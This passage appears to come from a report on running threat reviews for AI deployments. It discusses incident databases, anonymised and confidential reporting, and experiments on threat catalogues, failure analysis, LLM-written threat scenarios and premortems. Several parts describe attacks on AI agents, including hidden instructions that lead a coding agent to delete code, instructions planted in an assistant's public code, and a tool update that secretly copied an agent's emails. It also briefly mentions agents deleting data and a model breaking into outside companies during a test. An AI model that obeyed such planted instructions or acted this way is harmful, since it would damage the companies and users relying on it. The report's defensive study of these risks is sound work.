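- relevance and clarity of the use case
- completeness of the narrative
- quality of the red-teaming objective
- assumptions about the attacker
- broader considerations, such as missing perspectives
- impact on different groups
- measures of success
- less visible risks and knock-on effects

The coding agent scenario would do fairly well on narrative, since it specifies the components and their limits. It would do badly on the attacker, because it leaves out who wants to delete the company's code and whether they chose this company or hoped to catch any agent. That matters at the third step, because an attacker who knows which model the company uses can tailor the instructions to it. The impact category would prompt the team to ask whether customers also rely on the repository.

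Choong and colleagues have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts, and they leave open whether some categories should count for more than others. The guiding questions for the red-teaming objective repeat two of those for the use case, apparently by mistake, although the researchers do explain that the objective should be concrete, measurable and realistic. The scenarios could also share blind spots, since one model wrote them all and the risk categories came mainly from one NIST document. The researchers acknowledge their reliance on the NIST document.

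At every step, the facilitator should ask what the team would see if the safeguard did not work. This is the most important question for a threat review, and the rubric lacks it. If nobody can answer, the step needs a different request for evidence.

### What incident collections contain and miss

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. It held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), whose author directs the organisation behind the database. The number of incidents is smaller, because several reports may concern the same event. Anyone can submit a report, people review it, and both people and software classify it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor, in which software searches the world's news and groups articles about the same event. It also covers "hazards", events that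 could plausibly have led to harm.

Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about. Journalists may write dozens of articles about a chatbot that insults a celebrity and none about an agent that corrupts a supplier's records. Harm inside a company is especially easy to miss, and many high-risk agents work there. A scenario's absence from these collections is therefore not good evidence that it is unlikely.

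The totals also don't show whether AI is becoming safer. McGregor distinguishes the amount of exposure from the harm per unit of exposure. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies deploy more of them. In a hypothetical case, if companies used coding agents ten times as much and accidents per task fell by half, accidents would still rise fivefold.

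The balance between accidents and attacks also depends on who is collecting. In the In-Q-Tel analysis that Brennen cites, which stops at 2021, 95% of incidents were unintentional, with causes including user error, discrimination and changes in the data a system receives. That figure is out of date, because generative AI has since made deliberate misuse much easier, and McGregor describes the number of misuse incidents as "approaching an infinity". Of 13 recent ATLAS case studies, numbered 47 to 59, nine are exercises by researchers and four are real incidents, and all four incidents were deliberate. But ATLAS exists to record attacks, so this doesn't show that accidents have become rare. A facilitator should choose some accidents and some attacks, without copying the proportions in any one collection.

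Reports of near misses are scarce, though they may be the most useful material for a review because they show which safeguards failed and which one held. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that "could have" caused harm in their definition of an incident, but defining near misses as incidents doesn't ensure that anyone reports them. The failed attack on Amazon's assistant became known partly because the planted instructions were in public code. If an engineer at a private company had found and removed something similar, probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

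Companies also have more incentive to disclose security problems than accidents. McGregor calls AI security "commercially simpler" than accidents, and notes that companies work together on security problems to make their products more secure. Accident records help engineers build better products, but they may also help an injured customer win a lawsuit. He suggests that governments collect records of accidents from their own use of AI, since they deploy a lot of it and have their own interest in the records.

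There is no record of AI catastrophes to draw on. Jackson observes that much thinking about AI has concentrated on extreme futures, either abundance or human extinction. In earlier work, he and a colleague explored outcomes between these extremes by using past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies for AI scenarios, with losses ranging from millions to billions of dollars. Even the largest scenarios fell well below a national or global catastrophe.

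A team can go further by building an unprecedented sequence out of steps that each have a precedent. An agent has found an open connection, agents have deleted data, and people have ignored correct alarms. The team can ask what would happen if all three occurred on one night in a system that controls something more dangerous than source code. This makes a scenario harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it favours disasters that resemble earlier failures. Jackson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that nobody can foresee all the ways in which failures will interact in complex, tightly connected systems. Some catastrophes might therefore come from combinations that no team would think to assemble, and a review that covers every scenario in its library does not protect against them.

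### Anonymising an incident

Companies might share more incident reports if nobody could trace the reports back to them. MITRE (2024) launched a scheme for sharing anonymised reports in October 2024. Anyone can submit an attack or accident involving an AI system in use, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives the anonymised data, which gives companies an incentive to contribute. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE body that runs the project, planned to speed up this sharing the following year. Only members receive the data, so outsiders can't judge how many reports the scheme has gathered or how useful they are.

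A safe account leaves out the names of people, companies and products, exact dates, and any quotation a search engine could find. Deciding what to keep is harder. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) lists four subjects worth sharing: the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Its records are based on STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about attacks between security teams. These subjects help a security team recognise the same attack, but threat reviewers also need to know what people believed beforehand, why the belief seemed reasonable, what had changed since anyone checked it, and what finally limited the harm.

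Another MITRE ATLAS case study shows how easily an editor could lose the lesson. Someone impersonated the email company Postmark and published a tool that let AI agents send messages through its service. The first versions worked properly. Once the tool had passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher released a version that secretly copied every email to him. An anonymous account might read:

> A company's AI agent sent messages using a free tool from a public collection. The tool also sent copies to a stranger.

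Nobody could identify the company from this, but a team would probably conclude that it should inspect tools before installing them. That would not have helped, because the early versions were harmless. A better account keeps the sequence:

> A company adopted a free tool for its AI agent after seeing that it worked and was widely used. Later versions installed automatically, and one of them started sending copies of the agent's messages to the tool's publisher. The agent's work looked normal, and nobody compared the new version with the old one.

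In this version, the false assumption is that a check made at installation still holds after an update. The fictional company's package server depends on the same assumption, though it has nothing to do with email.

The better account is also easier to recognise. Many security engineers would know the case from the pattern alone, and most people who followed AI news in 2026 would recognise an account of a model breaking into outside companies during a test. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so calling one "a leading developer" conceals little. The editor can change details that don't affect the cause, such as the industry or the type of message, or merge two similar incidents. The account then needs a note saying that some details are invented, or a team may draw conclusions from those details.

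If participants recognise an anonymised incident, they can expose its source, which discourages further reports. Recognition can also weaken the session, because people who know how an incident ended tend to explain why their own company is different. Anonymisation is worth the effort mainly for incidents that are not public. For a famous incident, it may be better to name the company and use the published investigation, which has far more detail than an anonymous summary.

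### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has the most developed model for collecting such incidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

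The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read each one and may telephone the person who sent it. They then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and keep no copy. The public database gives the month instead of the date and a six-hour period instead of the time, and it leaves out the airline's name. It keeps the type of aircraft, the weather, the stage of the flight and the reporter's own account, which usually show why the incident happened.

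The FAA also may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, except where there was an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation.

Britain's CHIRP, which began in 1982, is an independent charity. It protects reporters mainly through confidentiality and approaches their employer or the regulator only with their consent. Like ASRS, it asks reporters to identify themselves, because staff can't question an anonymous source or check whether the account makes sense. Both programmes remove the name after they understand the event. A company that collects its own near misses through an anonymous web form can't ask follow-up questions, so it loses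 many of the details about what people believed at the time.

The aviation model carries over to AI only in part. There are thousands of similar flights every day, so an anonymous report could come from almost any crew, but a report of an unusual failure in a leading AI model could come from very few teams. Pilots mostly fear losing their licences, which the regulator can promise not to suspend or revoke. AI engineers have no such licences and are more likely to fear their employer, a confidentiality agreement or a lawsuit. MITRE can keep a name secret, but it can't waive a penalty or block a claim for damages. Confidential reports are also not a random sample, and NASA warns users of its database that they can't infer from it how common a problem is.

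The closest equivalent among AI developers is a private exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that member companies signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. Participants share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. An accident caused by a badly configured test network does not fit neatly into any of those categories. The forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reporting, and that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. Its members would benefit from weaker reporting duties, but the history of ASRS supports its point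 about fear of penalties. The forum also reports "concrete" safety improvements from the first year of sharing, but does not describe any.

### The dispute over publishing detailed scenarios

A scenario specific enough to test a safeguard may also be specific enough to help someone defeat it. ATLAS advises organisations to limit what they publish about their AI systems, and it lists searching published research on AI vulnerabilities as a technique that attackers use. But ATLAS is also a public collection of such research, and its case study on Amazon's assistant reproduces the malicious instructions in full.

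The case for publishing is that attackers share methods anyway, and defenders can't prepare for methods they don't know about. This argument is most convincing for techniques that criminals already use. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes and reaches small companies that no trusted group would invite. Cunningham and Dotter's project plans to release code, as well as descriptions, so that defenders can imitate attacks on their own chatbots. Choong and colleagues argue that even organisations with sensitive data should be able to share their general scenarios while withholding the data and results.

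Opponents reply that a clear, tested procedure helps less skilled attackers most. A company also can't fix every system on the day a library describes a new attack, and some weaknesses of language models can't be fully fixed. The objection is strongest for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and a missing technical step may stop an attacker.

Restricted sharing is the usual compromise, and both MITRE's scheme and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange use it. But the companies it excludes may need the information most. A small firm that deploys someone else's agent is unlikely to belong to either.

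Threat reviews can avoid much of the dispute, because a team needs less detail than an attacker does. To ask what would stop the coding agent from following hidden instructions, the facilitator has to know that such instructions exist, where they could appear and what they could make the agent do, but she doesn't need wording that would work. If the team decides to test the safeguard, a security engineer can obtain or write the wording separately. In a biological scenario, the group can examine who would notice a suspicious series of questions, and it doesn't need to see the answers to do so. A company should usually guard its findings more closely than its scenarios, because the findings show an attacker which safeguards nobody has tested.

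## Experiments on working from lists, catalogues and past incidents

A facilitator who has a threat library and some past incidents must decide when to show them to the team and how far to trust the threats the team then identifies. Most of the relevant experiments come from computer security and medicine. Researchers measured the quality of the threats people identified, how many they missed and whether two teams agreed.

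### Threat catalogues in air traffic management

The closest test of a threat library concerned remotely operated airport towers, where controllers use cameras and radar to direct aircraft from a distant building. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, describes two experiments in which people had to identify threats to such a tower and propose countermeasures. Some participants used a specialist catalogue from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, with 32 threats in 155 pages. Others used a general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages.

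Independent industry experts rated the quality of each analysis from 1 to 5. Counting threats would have been pointless, because anyone can copy them from a catalogue. An analysis scored 2 if its threats or controls were not specific to the scenario, and 4 if they were.

| Group | Average for threats | Average for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Students, specialist catalogue (5 pairs) | 3.33 | 3.27 |
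| Students, general catalogue (4 pairs) | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Professionals with security expertise and a catalogue (4 people) | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Professionals with security expertise, no catalogue (5 people) | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Professionals without security expertise, with a catalogue (6 people) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The 18 students knew almost nothing about air traffic management. They found the specialist catalogue more useful for identifying threats, scoring it 3.60 out of 5, against 3.11 for the general one. But the threats they identified with it were only slightly better and their controls slightly worse, and neither difference was statistically significant. Labunets also tested whether the two catalogues were equivalent, treating any gap below 0.7 points as unimportant, but the results supported equivalence only at a lenient 10% significance level. With nine pairs, the study could easily have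 missed a moderate difference. Still, the students' preference was a poor guide to the quality of their work, so a company that chooses a threat library by asking its teams which they prefer may learn little about how well it works.

The 15 professionals came from Italian air traffic companies and worked alone. The catalogue seems to have made a large difference to the nine with security expertise. The p-values were 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls, meaning that gaps this large would be rare if catalogues had no effect. These are close to the lowest p-values possible with so few people. There are only 126 ways to divide nine people into groups of four and five, so an exact test could not have given a p-value below 0.016 even if every catalogue user had beaten everyone else. Labunets made 18 such comparisons across the two experiments, and four reached the usual 5% level, compared with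 the one or so expected by luck. The benefit to experts is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

It remains unclear whether a catalogue can replace expertise. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* that professionals without security expertise who used a catalogue matched security experts without one. In Labunets's later analysis, the non-experts scored 2.50 and the experts 2.80. Tests established neither a difference between the groups nor their equivalence, because the groups were too small. Even the experts' score was below "fair", so matching it would have been a modest achievement. A small firm should not assume that giving its developers a list of ten AI threats replaces a security engineer.

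One rater called the best analysis by a professional excellent because no other included a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe distance between aircraft. The others had named dangers to the computers and cameras but not the harm the tower exists to prevent. A team reviewing a coding agent could make the same mistake by working through a list of attacks on language models and never asking what would happen to the company's customers.

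Novice participants used the catalogue as a starting point, while security experts saw it as a checklist for after brainstorming. One expert advised, "The first step is to use your own experience." A professional working without a catalogue watched neighbours get lost in the general one and keep returning to the same two or three items. The experts' advice is plausible, but Labunets did not compare a group that brainstormed first with one that read the catalogue first.

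### What people fail to notice when a list has gaps

Older evidence suggests that people can overlook what a list leaves out. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers call this a fault tree because each possible fault branches into its causes. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

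Other participants saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably did not cover everything. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" in the shortened tree |
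|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The 46.8% in the first row is the sum of what people with the full tree gave to the starting system (19.5%), ignition (14.4%), mischief (5.1%) and "other" (7.8%). People with the shortened tree gave most of that share to the remaining named branches. For example, they gave the battery 43.2%, compared with 26.4% from people with the full tree.

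The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have made, while students with the same tree made 16%. However, the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern in a later experiment, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust fully. An experienced team should therefore notice more of a library's gaps than a novice team, but probably not most of them.

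In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start for any reason. This result is more worrying for a threat review because it suggests that an incomplete library could make a deployment look safer than it is.

The way a list divides its contents matters too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. A library with twelve entries on malicious instructions and one on accidental deletion may therefore make accidents look unimportant. More recent evidence supports a closely related effect, in which people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided. Ding and Feldman repeated four earlier studies of this effect with 603 Americans. In 2025, Peer Community In, a scheme in which researchers review each other's work, judged that the new studies had largely confirmed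 the original findings, though with weaker effects.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people adjust so little for causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that the diagram's makers left out only trivial things. A facilitator can take a simple precaution against each. She can have the team write its own list before it sees the library, define the entries clearly, and tell the team what the library was not meant to cover. If she uses MITRE ATLAS, for example, she should say at the start that it describes attacks and leaves out accidents.

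Participants in the experiment worked alone, estimating percentages for a familiar machine, whereas a review team searches for hazards together and can ask the people who built the system. These differences are important, but many review sessions end with the question "Is there anything else?", which plays the same role as the "other" branch. If nobody suggests anything, that is only weak evidence that the list was complete.

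More specific questions should work better. Slovic and colleagues list what experts tend to overlook, including human error, how a system works as a whole, and events that disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. The team with the coding agent could ask whether any single failure would disable both the monitor and the means of stopping the run. The team could also check every component added since the last review, which would have brought up the package server even if the library had no entry for it.

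### How many threats analysts miss, and whether teams agree

Even a complete list of threat categories doesn't ensure that people will find the threats in each. STRIDE, a technique developed at Microsoft, has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts use a diagram of a system to look for these kinds of threats to each part.

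In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE. They measured how many valid threats the students produced per hour, how many of the listed threats were wrong, and how many real threats the students missed. Most of the listed threats were correct, but the students missed more than half of those they should have found.

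Precision is the share of listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of real threats that analysts list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) uses these terms in discussing this work. Precision is much easier to check, because a reviewer only has to read the list, whereas measuring recall requires first establishing which threats should be on it. A manager who reads a list of twenty plausible threats can easily mistake its precision for recall. The students were beginners, so experienced teams may do better, but a reader can't tell from the list alone whether they have.

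Hospitals have tested a similar method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams, each drawn from several professions, that separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm patients if the dose is wrong. In an earlier comparison of the two teams' lists, most of the failures on one were missing from the other. The two workshops on blood-thinning drugs agreed similarly little, but they used different methods. These two teams used the same method, so following the same method evidently doesn't guarantee that teams will list the same failures.

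Shebl and colleagues then checked the teams' work against other evidence. Observation on the wards confirmed that the teams had described the process accurately. But both teams had missed failures that other healthcare staff pointed out, and failures recorded in the hospital's own incident database. Neither team had included omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

People who knew the process well and mapped it correctly still left out its most frequently reported failure, which is perhaps the best argument for bringing past incidents into a review. Incident databases also have gaps, since staff don't report everything, but comparing a team's list with one takes little time. For an AI deployment, someone could sort the previous year's internal incident reports by type and, after the team has made its list, check whether the most common types are on it.

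The scores deserve less trust than the lists. Teams usually multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and deal with the highest first. Shebl and colleagues object that the scales only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. In an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360 and so ranked lower, although it was far more severe (9 versus 5).

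Staff at the same hospital disagreed widely when they scored alone. For 17 of the 34 failures, their scores for severity, frequency or detectability differed by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale. They then met, agreed on final scores, dropped two failures and added four. The meeting improved the list, but agreement on a score doesn't prove that the score is right. The individual scores are also worth keeping, because their spread shows where people know different things.

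Some disagreement in ratings reflects real differences between workplaces. When two institutions analysed the same whole-body radiation treatment, their ratings often differed because they worked in different ways, according to *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*. So if an infrastructure engineer gives "nobody stops the run" a 2 and the engineer on night duty gives it a 9, the facilitator should ask the night engineer what happens on that shift instead of averaging the scores to 5.5.

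These analyses also take time that staff may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. They dropped seven for lack of time and three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary. Only one of the eight completed analyses began with a reported incident; the others concerned new or recently changed processes. An organisation should expect similar attrition in threat reviews, and more if it works from a 621-entry catalogue.

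### Past incidents as prompts

An incident can remind a team of something it would have missed, as the omitted doses show, but it can also distort the team's sense of what is likely. People tend to judge an event as more probable when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who noticed that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as roughly the worst that could happen. A team that has just heard about an agent deleting one folder may likewise prepare only for the loss of one folder. After presenting an incident, the facilitator should ask what would have made it worse.

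News coverage can also skew judgement. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers, which ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. Public estimates of deaths from each cause followed the coverage closely. Slovic and colleagues caution that influence may run both ways, since newspapers also print what readers already care about. AI incident collections depend heavily on the press, so a facilitator who chooses cases from them at random would probably import some of this bias. Reports from inside the organisation help correct it.

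The first experiments with AI incidents and generated harms date from 2023 and 2024. In a university course on AI ethics, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari had students explore the AI Incident Database. Afterwards, the students had a stronger sense of how common and severe AI harms are, and were more convinced that designers should prevent them. The researchers did not test whether the students later built safer systems.

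Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, displayed news reports of related incidents as someone wrote a prompt for an AI application. It also used a language model to suggest uses, affected people and possible harms. In a trial, 42 people who were building AI prototypes found the tool more useful than existing resources. They also became better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own. This improvement is encouraging because it suggests that they learned more than how to read the tool's suggestions. But it came soon after they had used the tool, and getting better at naming harms may not change what they build.

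AHA!, a tool that Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023, generated examples of harm that AI systems might cause. It combined typical AI failures with the groups of people they might affect, and both crowd workers and a language model completed the resulting stories. For five proposed AI systems, this produced 4,113 examples. People and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals found harms in the examples that they thought they would otherwise have missed. They disagreed about whether to consult such a tool at the outset or as a later check, a question the air traffic experiments also left open. Some worried that teams would spend their time sorting through examples instead of thinking of their own.

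These trials measured awareness, the number and variety of harms named, or users' opinions, so they did not test whether naming harms helps prevent them. In 2015, Yskout and colleagues tested a different kind of catalogue by examining the designs people produced. They gave software designers with limited security expertise a collection of proven security solutions, but their designs were no more secure than those of designers without it.

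### Scenarios written by AI models

Language models can turn a system diagram into a list of threats within minutes. In one of the more informative trials, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (*Auspex*, 2025) built a tool for security staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase. The user uploads a diagram, and a model describes the components, their connections and the points where data enters. The user corrects this description if necessary and chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst. The model then writes threat scenarios and assigns each to categories such as those of STRIDE. The model's instructions at each stage include advice from the bank's experienced analysts.

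For the trial, Auspex used GPT-4-Turbo to write 246 scenarios for eight real banking systems, about 31 for each. An expert who had already analysed the system by hand judged each scenario. The experts marked 142 scenarios (58%) as realistic and 85 (35%) as false positives, meaning threats that were not real or not possible. They marked 16 scenarios as both, so these percentages are approximate. Many of these problems came from one system, a shared platform of a kind that Auspex was not mainly designed for.

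A team that spent five minutes on each scenario would need more than two and a half hours for one system, including almost an hour on threats that could not happen. That is still far less than the weeks or months that Crossman and colleagues say a manual analysis takes. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4-Turbo and would probably write fewer impossible scenarios.

A bigger problem is that the trial measured only something like precision. Crossman and colleagues could have checked what Auspex missed by comparing its output with eight manual analyses, but they decided against it because the bank's experts worked in such different ways. So nobody knows whether the 142 realistic scenarios included the most serious ones. The experts were also volunteers from the company that built the tool.

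Crossman and colleagues asked the experts to correct the categories that Auspex had assigned, and for seven of the eight systems the experts changed nothing. Crossman and colleagues take this to mean that the categories needed little or no correction. This is the trial's most favourable result, but it may be the least reliable, because the experts also left the categories unchanged on dozens of scenarios they had just rejected as false. They may have agreed with every label, or they may not have checked carefully. Including a few deliberately wrong labels would have shown which.

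Earlier tools have had even weaker tests. Crossman and colleagues describe five and note that no evaluation had shown whether working analysts found them valuable. One of the five, ThreatModeling-LLM, was evaluated numerically. Its developers used Microsoft's threat modelling software to produce threats for 50 banking systems, had experts check them, trained the model on 40 of the systems and tested it on the other 10. Scores improved with training, but the reference answers came mainly from the Microsoft software, so a model could score well and still miss threats that the software had missed.

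A generated list also depends on the information the model receives. If the coding-agent team uploaded a diagram drawn in March, which would not show the package server, the model would have little reason to write a scenario about that server. A stronger model would probably write better scenarios, but they would still be based on the outdated diagram. The list might still look thorough, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that few people would notice the omission. Someone should compare the diagram with the current system before the model generates anything.

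It also makes sense to withhold the generated list until the team has written its own, so that the team can see which threats only the model found and which only the people found. The company can stop using the model if it adds nothing for several sessions. If the people add nothing, they may know less about their system than they think, or they may have seen similar lists too often.

A company can roughly estimate a tool's recall from its own past incidents. It gives the model a system's diagram and documents as they stood before an incident, then checks whether the incident's causes appear among the scenarios. Incidents that never became public are best for this, because the famous ones may be in the model's training data. Ten or twenty such trials would not give a precise figure, but they would be enough to identify a tool that misses most of what went wrong. The company could also give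 the same documents to a team of employees who had not heard of the incidents, and compare their scenarios with the model's.

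## Experiments on how review teams are questioned

The wording of a question can change what a team tells the facilitator. One facilitator might ask what could go wrong with the coding agent, while another might say that it has gone wrong and ask why. Psychologists have tested such differences in wording since the 1970s, mostly with students, auditors and intelligence analysts. None of the experiments described here involved an AI deployment.

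### The premortem and the misquoted 30%

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the usual procedure. After a briefing on the plan, the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, and then they take turns reading one out until the lists are exhausted. Klein, the psychologist who devised the method, wanted to make it safe for people to voice doubts. In one of his examples, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm for military planners would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

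The only research Klein cites for the method is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In the study, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study therefore did not show what Klein claims, which is that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". If the coding-agent team listed 13 reasons for a failure instead of 10, the extra three could be serious flaws or padding.

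The misquotation has spread and become more exaggerated. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, repeated it in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) passed it on to software designers. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (Salgin, Calzo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, although the original result concerned the length of a list. A company that quotes the figure in support of its review programme learns nothing from it about the programme's sensitivity.

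### What premortems change

Several later experiments measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions were a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, an open critique, and a control. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students proposed solutions, confidence rose again, and it rose most in the premortem group.

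Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a university's instruction to change their email passwords within five days. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference.

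Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. None of these experiments gave some people a sound plan and others a flawed one, so nobody knows whether a premortem lowers confidence more when the plan is bad. If it doesn't, the drop isn't evidence of the plan's quality. The rebound is also a problem. If the head of engineering asked the team how confident it felt at the end of a session, she might get a reassuring answer based on proposed fixes that nobody had tried.

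Gallop's experiment is more useful because it measured the risks themselves. He gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Working in teams of four to six, they had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Some teams used a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics who did not know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality" risk. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks that had been missed in the historical case behind the scenario. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports that the premortem did better in three of his hypothesis tests.

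The 101 participants formed only about 17 to 25 teams, however, so the sample is smaller than 101. Klein's procedure also includes silent writing, which ordinary brainstorming leaves out. Silent writing could help whatever question a team is asked, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the question. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors, in which those using a premortem also identified more and better fraud risks than those brainstorming.

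Separate evidence supports letting people think alone first. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Discussion still helped in *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment*, where audit teams ended up with fewer ideas overall than their members had listed beforehand, but more good ones, including some that were new. The largest test in a real workplace, *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), can't be used because it has been retracted. It had reported results from 2,614 auditors that favoured structured turns over open discussion.

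Experiments at Michigan Technological University in 2017 compared the premortem with stronger alternatives. In the first, teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, without taking longer. This is some of the best evidence available because the experiment measured what people did after the discussion. In the second, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task. Those who did a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than those who imagined the worst case, but they produced different kinds. In the third, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more reasons. A facilitator who already asks for the worst case may therefore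 gain little by switching to a premortem, but could gain something by asking both questions.

The reasons people give for an imagined failure can also excuse them from responsibility. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. These people worked alone on personal tasks, but an engineering team could similarly blame a failure on a brilliant attacker or a careless cloud provider. The facilitator can accept such a reason and then ask what the team could have done about it.

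Teams don't always change their plans, even when they find reasons for failure that are within their control. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Salgin and colleagues had more success at an American health centre, where one group designed a procedure and another imagined its failure. The second group found 28 failures and proposed 19 solutions, 16 of which went into the final version. It may have helped that this group wasn't criticising its own work, although a single case can't establish that.

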